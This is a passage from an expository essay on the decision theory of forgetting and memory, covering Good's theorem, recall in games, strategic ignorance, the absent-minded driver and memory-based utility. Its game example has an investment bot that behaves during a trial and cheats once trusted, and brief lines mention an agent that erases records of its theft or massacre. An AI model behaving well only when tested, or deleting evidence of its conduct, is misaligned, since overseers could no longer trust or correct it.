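Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over all answers gives the theorem, because the terms for a* sum to EU(a*), its expected utility without the answer. The informed agent does strictly better if some possible answer would make a different act better than a*.

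The same inequality limits what an agent can gain by forgetting. An agent that keeps the answer until it acts gets the value on the left side, and one that expects to forget it gets the value on the right. The middle step of the proof also covers an agent that has already heard the answer. If it forgets, it will choose a*, and whatever the answer was, a* is no better than the act it would choose while remembering it. So the agent gains nothing by forgetting the answer, even if it was bad news.

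Suppose one of two drawers holds a prize worth 10 and the other is empty. An agent that remembers where the prize is gets 10, while one that has forgotten has to guess and gets 5 on average. Before it learns where the prize is, the agent would therefore give up as much as 5 to make sure it remembers. A memory that could never change any choice is worth nothing, so an agent does better to delete it if storing it uses resources the agent values.

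Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" without its presuppositions. The proof assumes that learning and remembering have no cost, and that the agent neither enjoys nor suffers from a memory for its own sake. It also assumes that what the agent knows doesn't affect anything else that matters to the outcome, such as how other people behave. The agent that acts must want the same things as the agent that decides whether to learn, and it must replace its old probabilities with its probabilities given the answer, then maximise expected utility.

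### When others know what an agent remembers

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a game between Alice, who has a little money, and an investment bot called Bobble. Alice can walk away or trust Bobble. If she trusts it, Bobble first goes through a free trial without access to her money. If it tries to cheat during the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it behaves, it gets the money and can either invest it or run off with it. Here is a version with invented numbers:

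| What happens | Alice gets | Bobble gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 1 | 0 |
| Bobble cheats in the trial | 2 | 0 |
| Bobble behaves in the trial, then cheats | 0 | 15 |
| Bobble behaves both times | 10 | 10 |

If Bobble remembers the trial, it does best to behave until it has the money and then cheat. Alice foresees this and walks away, so she gets 1 and Bobble gets 0. If Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over, it has to follow the same rule during the trial and after it. Behaving with probability p each time gives it an expected payoff of 15p(1 − p) + 10p² = 15p − 5p², which is highest at p = 1. So Bobble behaves both times, Alice trusts it, and each of them gets 10.

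Berker and colleagues define the *value of recall* as a player's utility with perfect recall (remembering everything it has known and done) divided by its utility without perfect recall. They prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero for both players, even if only one of them gains perfect recall.

Bobble would give up almost 10 to forget the trial, but only if Alice could tell that it had forgotten. If it forgot in secret, Alice would still expect it to cheat and would walk away. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) therefore studies a pill that erases selected memories in full view of the other players. A player can take it once and remembers having taken it. The pill has no direct effect on anyone's payoff.

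In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of agents' names. The buyer won't pay before checking the list, and once he has read it he has no reason to pay. Suppose the list is worth 100 to him and the price is 60. If he can commit to forgetting the list unless he buys it, then after reading it he can pay and gain 40, or refuse and gain nothing. He pays, so the spy can safely show him the list. Both gain from the buyer's ability to commit to forgetting, even though he never actually forgets anything.

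People can't prove that they have forgotten something, and a computer program might keep a hidden copy of it. Schlegel and Sun suggest running AI agents inside trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a processor where outsiders can check which program is running. Researchers have found ways to extract information from this hardware, so confidence that an agent has forgotten something depends on how well the hardware is protected against such attacks.

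Without other players, forgetting has no such advantage. Berker and colleagues show that perfect recall never reduces the utility of a single player who plays optimally, since the player can always ignore what it remembers. How much the player gains from recall depends on the problem. In one of their examples, a player called Lenny must choose "left" in the first half of n rounds and "right" in the second half, but his memory resets after every round. With perfect recall he would always succeed, but without it he can do no better than choose at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. Another player, Dory, sees which of n equally likely events has happened and has to name it twice. She forgets it before the second time, so her chance of success falls from 1 to 1/n.

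A player gains nothing from memory if there are no chance events and it never returns unknowingly to the same decision, because it can work out every move in advance. Remembering also doesn't give a player information it never had. In one of the single-player games, the best expected utility is 2/3 without recall and 3/2 with it. It would be 2 if the player could also see a chance event that is hidden from it.

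Berker and colleagues show that recall can hurt a single player that chooses each move while taking its other moves as fixed. In one game, such a player always gets 1 without recall. With recall, it can settle into a pattern worth almost nothing, where it avoids a good path because it would make a bad choice further along. The bad choice persists because the player never gets far enough for it to matter. They treat this as a fault in the standard for calling a pattern stable, and show that perfect recall does no harm under a stricter standard.

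### When the later self wants something else

Someone who plans in the morning to stay sober may want a drink by evening. Suppose a drink brings 4 units of pleasure tonight and does either 6 or 14 units of harm tomorrow, with equal probability. In the morning, he weighs pleasure and harm equally, so he wants to abstain in both cases. In the evening, he counts tomorrow's harm at half its size.

If he knows that the harm is 6, he counts it as 3 and drinks, because the drink is worth 4 to him. If he knows that it is 14, he abstains. If he doesn't know, he expects 10, counts it as 5, and also abstains. A free test in the morning would therefore give him an even chance of drinking and losing 2 by his morning standards, an expected loss of 1. If he has already taken the test and learned that the harm is 6, he would pay up to 2 to forget the result before evening, provided that his evening self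 didn't guess why he had no result.

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse this kind of conflict as a game between a person's successive selves. Each self can learn for free about the future harm from consuming something, but can't commit later selves to any choice. They show that the person may stop learning while still uncertain, to restrain later consumption. According to the paper, every equilibrium of this kind is better for the successive selves than the one in which they learn everything.

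Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, apply a similar idea to memory. People with weak willpower work harder when they believe in their abilities, so they can have a reason to forget evidence against those abilities. But someone who knows she has this motive may distrust a flattering memory.

Suppose a student will decide tomorrow whether to study for an exam. Studying takes 4 units of effort and brings a later benefit of 14 if she has talent and 6 if she doesn't. She thinks she is equally likely to have talent or not. Today she wants to study in either case. Tomorrow she will value the later benefit at half as much, so she will study if she thinks she has talent (7 against 4) or doesn't know (5 against 4), but not if she thinks she has none (3 against 4). If a practice test has shown that she lacks talent, forgetting the mark is worth up to 2 to her today, because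 she would then study.

Now suppose she always forgets bad marks and knows it. When she remembers no mark, she may have forgotten a bad one or never taken a test. If r is the probability that she took one, the chance that she lacks talent is 1/(2 − r), and she studies only if r is below 2/3. If r is 0.5, she always studies, and her expected gain by today's standards is 6, compared with 5.5 if she remembered every mark. If r is 0.8, she gives up whenever she remembers no mark, even if she never took the test, because she is too likely to have forgotten a bad one. Her expected gain is then 4, compared with 5.2 if she remembered every mark. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, too, positive thinking can either improve a person's welfare or be self-defeating.

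People also avoid information for the opposite purpose. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of participants ignored free calorie information, and this led those at risk to eat significantly more. According to the paper, ignorance gave them an excuse to indulge without guilt. So the fact that someone avoids information doesn't show which self benefits.

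### When the agent does not maximise expected utility

Many people violate *independence*, the axiom of expected utility that mixing two options with the same third option doesn't change which is better. They prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a three-in-four chance of getting nothing mixed into each option.

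Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, shows how a person with such preferences comes to refuse free information. Suppose she enters a draw with a one-in-four chance of winning. If she wins, she gets her choice of the certain 3,000 or the 80 percent chance of 4,000, and otherwise she gets nothing. She can make that choice before or after she hears the result of the draw.

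1. If she chooses before hearing, she is comparing a 25 percent chance of 3,000 with a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and she takes the second.
2. If she hears that she has won, she will take the certain 3,000. Hearing the result first therefore amounts to a 25 percent chance of 3,000.
3. She likes that less than the 20 percent chance of 4,000, so she declines to hear the result.

Wakker's argument applies to any violation of independence, as long as the person can rank all gambles consistently. An agent that never turns down free information must therefore satisfy independence, and Good's theorem implies that an agent maximising expected utility never needs to turn it down.

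The person in this example has a reason to avoid hearing the result, or to arrange in advance to forget it, but she has no reason to forget it after hearing it. If she knows she has won, she prefers the certain 3,000, and forgetting would lead her to give that up. The student with the bad mark, by contrast, wants to forget it after seeing it.

Critics might reply that she could plan to take the 80 percent gamble and stick to the plan, as advocates of resolute choice recommend. Wakker assumes, however, that she can foresee what she will choose after hearing the result and has no way to bind herself to anything else. He also assumes that the information doesn't frighten her, change her tastes or make the problem easier to think about. He admits that his argument may look circular, since he would explain any apparent counterexample as a failure of one of these conditions. One can therefore also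 read the argument as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. The economist Maurice Allais rejected independence because he thought the whole spread of possible results can matter before a draw and stop mattering afterwards.

Good's theorem can also fail for an agent whose probabilities or utilities are imprecise. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows this for several plausible decision rules, though the result depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices.

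### A driver who cannot tell two exits apart

Sometimes an agent can't avoid forgetting and has to plan around it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver in a bar planning his way home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

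If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing gives him 1 and always exiting gives him 0. Randomising helps because it lets him act differently at two exits that he can't tell apart, but he has to randomise separately at each exit. If he tossed a coin in the bar to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he would never get home. With a working memory he would get 4, so forgetting loses him 8/3.

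When he reaches an exit, he thinks about where he is. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he assigns a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. Suppose he now considers a new probability q of continuing, which he would use here and at any later exit. Its expected payoff is

0.6 × (4q − 3q²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

This is greatest at q = 1/3. He now wants to continue half as often as he planned, although his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an exit. From the bar, the new plan is worth only 1. If he adopted it, his beliefs about where he was would change, and he would want to revise it again. The only plan he would never want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 from the bar.

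Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency, because the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there and must treat what he does at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he continues at the other exit with probability 2/3. If he exits here, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues, he expects 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, so his expected payoff is again 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Neither action is better, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With any other fixed probability at the other exit, and beliefs consistent with it, one action would be strictly better than the other.

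The disagreement is about whether a driver who changes his mind at one exit also changes what he does at the other. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) connects it to the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, using a driver who always exits and now considers continuing. Since he always exits, he must be at the first exit. A causal reasoner considers only the effect of continuing here, so he expects to exit at the second and get 4. An evidential reasoner takes his choice as a sign that he will also continue at the second exit, so he expects to reach the motel and get 1. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out that the link between the two choices comes entirely from the driver's imperfect memory.

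Aumann and colleagues thought the driver could control his choice at the other exit only through a mysterious psychic process. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, answered that it would be just as mysterious if he could change his mind at one exit and learn nothing about what he would do in identical circumstances. They accept Aumann and colleagues' reasoning as one reasonable way to think at an exit, but not as the only one. They also agree that the driver should commit to the best plan made in the bar.

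The reply doesn't work if the driver can't randomise. If he will continue at the other exit, he should exit here, and if he will exit there, he should continue here, so he has reason to deviate from either fixed rule. He still has a best plan at the bar, which is always to continue. The online post *the absent minded driver* therefore asks why he shouldn't remember or recalculate that plan at each exit and follow it.

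Another response to the paradox is to deny that the driver's probabilities should change. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox depends on assuming that the driver should think longer trips more probable once he is at an exit, because they contain more exits. If every complete trip keeps the probability he gave it in the bar, and he judges new plans by these probabilities, the plan that was best in the bar is still best at the exit.

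However, an agent with beliefs of this kind can lose money. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case equivalent to a coin toss that sends a traveller down either a short road with one junction or a long road with two, where all the junctions look alike. A traveller who reaches a junction and still assigns probability one half to being on the short road will accept a bet that pays 1.10 on the short road and loses 1 on the long one. If a bookmaker offers the bet at every junction, the traveller wins 1.10 half the time and loses 2 the other half.

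*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) defends the change in probabilities using the example of a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits at each of two indistinguishable junctions with probability 1/2, so at the start its chance of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At a junction, the passenger puts that chance at 1/3. A ticket that costs 30 and pays 100 if the car reaches the end is therefore a bad purchase at the start but a good one at a junction, and the passenger is right to refuse it first and buy it later. Buying one at every junction brings an expected profit of 5, because a trip that reaches the end always includes two purchases.

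An agent that erases its own memory can put itself in the driver's position. One example is the agent that deletes all its memories from its theft onward and then steals again.

### Forgetting one's own conduct

Most of the information these agents would be better off without is about the world rather than their own actions, such as the spy's list, the harm from a drink and the result of a draw. The driver forgets that he passed an exit, which is his own action, but he doesn't choose to forget it and it leaves him worse off. Bobble gains by forgetting its own good behaviour in completing the trial.

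The student comes closest to the agent that commits a massacre and erases the record, because she removes evidence of her own poor performance to get a better result. But she gains only because the mark would have affected a later choice. Forgetting it after the exam would gain her nothing. By contrast, an agent whose utility penalises records can gain from erasing them even when nobody has any choices left to make.

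## When memories are part of what the agent values

A driver who killed someone in an accident may relive it every night for years. If she could forget it, the victim would still be dead, but her nights would be better. The memory itself harms her, so erasing it changes the outcome as well as the evidence. In the two-worlds case, the utility function that penalised a record also rewarded erasing it, but its designer meant the record only as a proxy for the killing.

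The simplest utility for an agent like the driver has one term for what happened and another for the memories the agent carries:

U = E(events) + M(memories).

Suppose the accident lowers E by 50 and remembering it lowers M by 9. Forgetting gives her back the 9 but none of the 50. The memory may also be useful, perhaps because it makes her drive more carefully. If that is worth b to her, and the treatment that removes the memory costs c, she gains by forgetting exactly when

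b + c < 9.

With b = 5 and c = 2, she should take the treatment, but with b = 8, she should keep the memory. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the memory is bad in itself.

### Memorable consumption

The standard economic model of consumption adds up the utility of each period, giving later periods less weight, and usually predicts that people will spread their spending evenly. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016), in *Memorable Consumption*, point out that this prediction doesn't fit a young couple who spend a quarter of their annual income on a wedding. The puzzle gets worse if people judge consumption by what they are used to, since a spectacular honeymoon would make everything after it look bleak. They argue that the couple spend this much because they expect to enjoy the memories for years.

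Minardi and Savochkin (2023), in *Time for Memorable Consumption*, give this idea a general form. If fₜ is what the agent consumes in period t, the value of its whole life is

V = Σ βᵗ [u(fₜ) + M(fₜ₋₁, …, f₀)].

Here u is the utility of consuming something now, M is the utility of remembering everything consumed before, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. M is negative when the memories are unpleasant. In a special case, a single number, the stock of memories, summarises the whole past. It follows a fixed rule,

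mₜ = ψ(mₜ₋₁, fₜ),

and mₜ₋₁ replaces M in the formula for period t. The stock is then the only state variable the agent needs for its memories.

Minardi and Savochkin note that the agent would prefer not to carry unpleasant memories forward, but in their model it has no way to drop them. If we add an action that resets the stock of memories to zero, we can calculate how much the agent would give up to forget. Suppose the discount factor β is 0.9 and the memory of an accident subtracts 1 from utility in every later period without fading. The total loss, discounted to the period of the accident, is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so the agent would give up as much as 9 units of utility to reset the stock. If the memory fades by half each period, the loss is only about 1.6.

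A reset also removes good memories. If the agent's wedding adds 2 per period to the same stock, the total is positive and a reset would make the agent worse off. The agent would still gain by forgetting only the accident, but to do that it would need to keep track of its memories separately.

### Telling memory from habit and anticipation

The past can affect present preferences even when pleasant or unpleasant memories play no part. Minardi and Savochkin give the example of a mother who gave her son a treat yesterday and wants to give today's treat to her daughter, out of fairness. Minardi and Savochkin use seven axioms to isolate the effect of memory. Three are standard: delaying everything by one period doesn't change the agent's preferences, the agent prefers to have good things sooner, and its preferences satisfy independence. Two more are technical. The remaining two concern the last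 period of the agent's life, when nothing it consumes can leave a memory that matters to it.

1. *Risk preference consistency* requires that the agent's ranking of options for the last period doesn't depend on what it consumed before. This rules out habit and a taste for variety. Someone who prefers *Swan Lake* to *The Nutcracker*, but would choose *The Nutcracker* after seeing *Swan Lake* the night before, violates it.
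2. *Memory-consumption tradeoff consistency* implies that the ranking of two earlier streams of consumption doesn't depend on what the last period will bring. This rules out anticipation. An agent that enjoys plain meals more when a feast is coming might rank two earlier weeks differently depending on whether it expects the feast. The full axiom also requires the agent to trade memories against last-period consumption at a consistent rate.

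Preferences satisfy all seven axioms exactly when the formula with M represents them. The preferences also determine β, u and M uniquely, except for the unit of utility, so an observer could in principle work out from an agent's choices how much it values its memories.

The version with a single stock needs an eighth axiom. If two pasts leave equally valuable memories, they must still do so after the agent adds the same consumption to both. The *peak-end rule*, a well-known finding in psychology, is that people judge a past episode by its most intense moment and its last one, and ignore how long it lasted. This rule violates the axiom. Suppose a memory's value is the average of the values of those two moments. An episode with a peak of −8 and an end of −2 then leaves a memory worth −5, as does one that was −5 throughout. If each continues for another minute at −1, the first memory is worth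 −4.5 and the second −3.

Under the rule, an agent can also improve a memory without erasing anything. In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, the psychologist Kahneman (2010) compared two patients who had a painful colonoscopy. One had a longer procedure and more total pain, but the other remembered his as worse because his pain peaked at the end. Kahneman reports that leaving the tube in for a few more minutes, with only mild pain, improves the memory. Suppose three successive minutes of pain have values of −2, −5 and −8. The event is worth −15 and the memory −8. Another minute at −2 lowers the event's value to −17 but raises the memory's to −5. A patient who counts both equally gains 1, while one who counts only the event loses 2.

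### Getting used to luxury

In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, memories are never unpleasant, but an agent could still gain by forgetting. The model has two state variables: the utility the agent currently gets from past memorable consumption, and the level of consumption the agent is used to. Consumption is memorable only if it exceeds the customary level by a large enough factor.

Suppose a diner is used to spending 20 on dinner and remembers only dinners that cost more than 1.5 times her customary amount. A dinner for 60 is memorable. If it moves her customary amount halfway to 60, from 20 to 40, the next dinner has to cost more than 60 to be memorable. This is why Gilboa and colleagues expect memorable consumption to come in occasional spikes, while models of habit usually predict smoother spending.

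The diner would be better off if she could lose her familiarity with luxury but keep her happy memories, because cheaper dinners would become memorable again. Losing only the happy memories would make her worse off but wouldn't change what she should do next, because this model adds the utility of those memories to the rest of her utility.

Memories can also make up for years of low income. Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite estimate that the welfare cost of fluctuations in household consumption caused by income shocks falls from 20.4 to 12.3 percentage points once they account for memorable goods. In their model, memories substitute for current memorable consumption, so an agent would lose most by forgetting a good holiday in a year when it couldn't afford another.

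### What to tell one's later self

In *Selective Memory of a Psychological Agent*, Hagenbach and Koessler (2021) treat memory as disclosure to one's later self. The first self learns a fact and decides whether to memorise it. It can leave no memory, but it can't leave a false one. The second self forms a belief based on the memory or its absence, then acts. Both selves have the same utility, which depends on the fact, the action and the second self's belief. Unlike the student who forgets her bad mark, this agent isn't trying to control a later self with weaker willpower. It also cares about more than what it will later believe, because acting on a mistaken belief can lower its utility.

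Suppose a pianist takes a test that measures her talent, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every result equally likely. She will later decide whether to enter a competition. Entering is worth θ − 0.25 to her. She also enjoys thinking that she is talented, which adds w times her estimate of θ to her utility.

If she can memorise any result she wants to, she can end up remembering all of them. Suppose she planned to forget every result below 0.5. She would then infer a talent of 0.25 from a missing result, so after scoring 0.4 she would rather remember that score. The same problem arises with any lower cut-off. Hagenbach and Koessler prove that an equilibrium with full memory exists for several broad classes of utility, because the second self can interpret a missing memory as the worst possible news.

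Accidental forgetting changes this. If one in six attempts to memorise a result fails, a missing result may have been forgotten by accident. If the pianist tried to memorise every result, a missing one would suggest a talent of 0.5, so she would be better off forgetting a score of 0.49. The table shows what she does in equilibrium for two values of w.

| Weight on self-image, w | Results she tries to keep | Her estimate if the result is missing |
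|---|---|---|
| 2 | Above 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.2 or above 0.4 | 0.4 |

With w = 2, forgetting a score of 0 leads her into a competition that lowers her utility by 0.25, but it improves her self-image by 0.58, so she keeps only good enough news. With w = 0.25, forgetting the same score would again lose her 0.25 but gain her only 0.1. She keeps the worst results because they stop her from entering the competition, keeps the best ones because they are both useful and pleasant, and forgets those in between. Hagenbach and Koessler find more generally that when forgetting does little material harm, the agent keeps only good enough news, and otherwise it keeps only extreme news.

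The pianist can deceive herself more if her later self is naive and always treats a missing result as average. With w = 2, she would then forget every score below 0.5.

### Looking forward with a one-day memory

In *Self-delusion in the pursuit of happiness*, Sommervoll (2010) studies agents he calls 1-korsakoffs, after a syndrome that causes severe amnesia. Such an agent enjoys looking forward to what it plans to consume in the next period, but it forgets the plan when the current period ends and does not remember its past consumption.

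Sommervoll proves that this agent is inconsistent over three or more periods if its best plan includes some consumption in every period. His example is a cake. In a three-day version with nine slices, suppose eating c slices brings √c units of utility, looking forward to c slices tomorrow brings half of √c, and each day counts half as much as the one before.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
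| Best plan on day 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Best plan on day 2 | Already eaten | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On day 1, the slices for day 2 have extra value because the agent can look forward to them. By day 2 it has already had that pleasure, so it saves more for day 3 than it had planned. It would want to make this change even if it remembered the plan perfectly, so forgetting doesn't cause the inconsistency. Minardi and Savochkin's agent avoids this problem because the memories its next choice will create are still in the future when it chooses.

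Changing the plan can even help. Without discounting, the total value over the three days is 6.5 if the agent sticks to its first plan and about 6.95 if it revises that plan, partly because on day 1 it enjoyed expecting four slices the next day.

In another of Sommervoll's examples, Sheila has won a trip to Rio and can take it this year, next year or the year after. Suppose the trip is worth 10, a year spent expecting to go the following year is worth 4, and each year counts 0.8 times as much as the one before. Going now scores 10, going next year scores 12 and going in the third year scores 9.6. She plans to go next year, but when next year comes she makes the same calculation and postpones again. By the time she goes, her undiscounted utility totals 18. If she had foreseen the second postponement, she would have compared 10 with 9.6 and gone at once, for a total of 10.

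If Sheila remembered her first postponement, she might stop believing her plans. So an agent that values anticipation could have a reason to erase the record of its broken plans. It might never get what it looks forward to. In Sommervoll's version with an uncertain lifespan, agents can keep postponing the trip until they die.

### The holiday that will be forgotten

Kahneman asked his audience to imagine that after their next holiday someone will destroy all their pictures and a drug will wipe out their memories of it. Would they choose the same holiday? Here are invented values for someone choosing between two trips:

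| Holiday | Experience | Memory | Total with memory | Total after the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Antarctica | 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

A traveller might normally choose Antarctica, but choose the beach if she were going to forget the trip. Her switch shows that memories matter to her. The experience matters to her too, or she would have no reason to take a trip she would forget. According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, many people say that if they were going to forget a trip, they would return to a place where they had been happy, while others wouldn't bother to go at all.

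Kahneman doubts that memories deserve so much weight. He estimated that in the four years after a three-week trip to Antarctica, the best holiday of his life, he had spent about 25 minutes remembering it. But this estimate counts only the time spent remembering, and someone might also value being able to remember.

Mogilner and Norton (2018), in *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, asked people to choose between feeling happy during a period and feeling happy when looking back on it. When the period was their whole life, 79 percent chose to feel happy during it, but only 49 percent did when it was the next hour. Among students choosing for a week's holiday, 74 percent chose to feel happy during it, but 60 percent did if they had first seen the week marked on a calendar of the whole year, which made it look short. These answers don't reveal one stable weight that people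 give to memory, and none of the questions involved amnesia.

If all the value of the holiday lies in the experience, the traveller has no reason to avoid the drug. If it all lies in the memory, the drug destroys all of it, and a convincing false memory of Antarctica would be as good as going. If it lies in both, she loses the 9 of her 15 units that come from the memory when she takes the drug, and a false memory would give her those 9 without the trip.

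She might instead value only true memories. She would still lose 9 by taking the drug, but a false memory would be worth nothing to her. Her utility then has to depend on both the true history and what she remembers. Minardi and Savochkin's function M depends only on what the agent actually consumed, so it can't distinguish a true memory from a false one.

### The operation that will be forgotten

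The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a similar case about pain, which *Parfit on Pains, Pleasures, and the Time of Their Occurrence* retells. A patient needs an extremely painful operation without anaesthetic, and drugs will then make the patient forget it. The patient wakes up with no memory of having gone to sleep. The nurse knows that one patient has already had a ten-hour operation and another will soon have a one-hour operation, but can't remember which one this is.

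If only the total amount of pain matters, the patient should hope for the one-hour operation. If only memories matter, the patient should be indifferent, since the drugs will leave no memory of either operation. Yet people tend to hope that they have already had the ten-hour operation. Parfit (1984) attributes this kind of attitude to a bias towards the future, meaning that we want our pains behind us and our pleasures ahead of us.

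For someone with this bias, pain matters whether or not they will remember it, but only until it is over. Before either operation began, the same patient would have hoped for the shorter one. Forgetting can't reduce pain that is still to come, and past pain no longer counts, so the drug can only spare the patient the distress of remembering.

In Kahneman's version of the case, the patient will be awake during surgery, screaming and begging the surgeon to stop, and will then take a drug that removes the memory. LitCharts reports his informal observation that most people seem fairly indifferent to this prospect, as if the pain would be a stranger's. Parfit's patient, by contrast, dreads an hour of pain even though drugs will erase the memory of it.

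The difference matters when a patient can choose in advance. Suppose each hour of pain is worth −1 and remembering a one-hour operation is worth −3. A patient who counts both pain and memory would choose one hour without the drug (−4) over ten hours with it (−10). A patient who counts only memory would choose the ten hours, and would accept any number of hours as long as the drug erased the memory.

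## Outcomes that include how they were reached

A patient who cares about the pain of an operation, even after a drug has erased the memory of it, cares about something that no longer has any trace in the mind. Decision theorists usually discuss this kind of concern for the past in cases where nobody forgets anything. They disagree about whether the past belongs in the description of an outcome or in the rule for choosing between outcomes.

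In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) called the end result of a choice alone a *culmination outcome*. A *comprehensive outcome* also includes the process of choosing, such as who chose and from which options. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. He ends up in the best chair either way, so the culmination outcome is the same.

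Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an earlier example of Sen's. A guest takes the middle slice of cake when offered three sizes, but the smallest when offered only the smallest and the middle one. His preference between those two slices reverses if the outcome is just the cake he gets, but in terms of comprehensive outcomes he does the same thing both times, leaving the largest slice for someone else.

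In the other example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but declines if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The menu matters here because it is evidence about the acquaintance. A complete description of the present world would include the acquaintance's habits, so a utility over final states could account for the refusal. Such a utility couldn't account for the polite guest's choice once the other plates had been cleared away, because the middle slice looks the same whether or not he left a larger one. If both people forgot the menu, the tea drinker might go back and be offered cocaine again, but the guest would still have been polite.

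### A mother, two children and one treat

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives an example in which the process involves chance. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright.

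No utility that depends only on who gets the treat can represent her preferences. If the outcome is worth 10 whichever child gets it, the toss is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10, which is no better than choosing a child outright.

Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abigail wins. The mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, but she can still choose Abigail, choose Benjamin or toss a coin, just as she could before the toss. If she looked only at what lies ahead and ranked these options as she did at the start, she would keep tossing the coin, and neither child would ever get the treat.

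Machina argues that a risk still counts after it has passed. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) quotes his view that such a risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. Benjamin had a real chance of getting the treat, and the mother takes that chance into account when she decides what to do next.

Bradley and Stefánsson suggest in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the chance might matter because a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half the good's value. Suppose a chance p of the treat is worth √p to each child, and the mother adds the two values. The table compares four rules she might follow.

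| The mother's rule | Abigail's chance | Benjamin's chance | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Benjamin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss once and abide by the result | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.41 |
| Toss, and toss once more if Abigail wins | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1.37 |
| Toss, but give the treat to Benjamin anyway | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A mother who would toss again only if Abigail won has favoured Benjamin from the start, even though a second toss looks as fair as the first. This is Bradley and Stefánsson's reason for not tossing again after heads. They also mention another possible reason, that the treat belongs to Abigail once she has won it.

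Gustafsson thinks the mother's preferences are better explained by a difference between outcomes. If it is rational for her to prefer the toss, then Abigail getting the treat fairly and Abigail getting it unfairly are different outcomes. He notes that the philosopher James Joyce gave much the same reply in 1999. Suppose either child getting the treat is worth 10 if the mother chose fairly and 6 if she didn't. Tossing the coin and abiding by the result is then worth 10, and choosing a child outright is worth 6. After heads, giving the treat to Abigail is still worth 10, while giving it to Benjamin against the coin is worth 6. So the mother maximises expected utility in the ordinary way when she tosses the coin and abides by the result.

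Under both explanations, the mother should act the same way here. Machina leaves the outcomes as they are and lets the past affect how she ranks them, while Gustafsson includes the past in the outcomes and lets her rank them by what is still to come.

### When the mother forgets the toss

Suppose the mother tosses the coin and sees heads, so Abigail wins, but then forgets the toss before she hands over the treat. Nobody else saw the coin. She will toss again for the same reason she tossed the first time, even though Abigail has already won a fair toss.

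Whether the second toss does any harm depends on what makes the procedure fair. If the mother was equally likely to forget after heads and after tails, each child still had an overall chance of one half, so the second toss does no harm on Bradley and Stefánsson's main account. But if Abigail gained a right to the treat by winning the first toss, and the second toss lands tails, she loses something she was entitled to.

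Now suppose the mother can choose to forget a toss, and does so only when Abigail wins. With one chance to forget, Abigail gets the treat only if she wins both tosses, so her overall chance is 1 in 4. With nine chances, she has to win ten tosses in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. In every case, the mother remembers a single fair toss whose result she followed.

A mother who values the children's actual chances, as in the table, has a reason not to forget selectively, since even one such lapse lowers the total from 1.41 to 1.37. If she values only having a memory of a fair toss, she has no such reason, and she may even have a reason to forget if she secretly favours Benjamin.

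Her memory is therefore useful even when it has no value of its own, because she has to know how the coin landed to abide by it. Under either explanation of her preferences, accidental forgetting can make her act against her values without changing them.

### Hammond's argument

The example of the mother matters to decision theorists partly because of an argument the economist Peter Hammond published in the 1980s. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) is a more recent treatment. The argument starts from two conditions on choices in a *decision tree*, a diagram of the choices and chance events an agent might face, in order.

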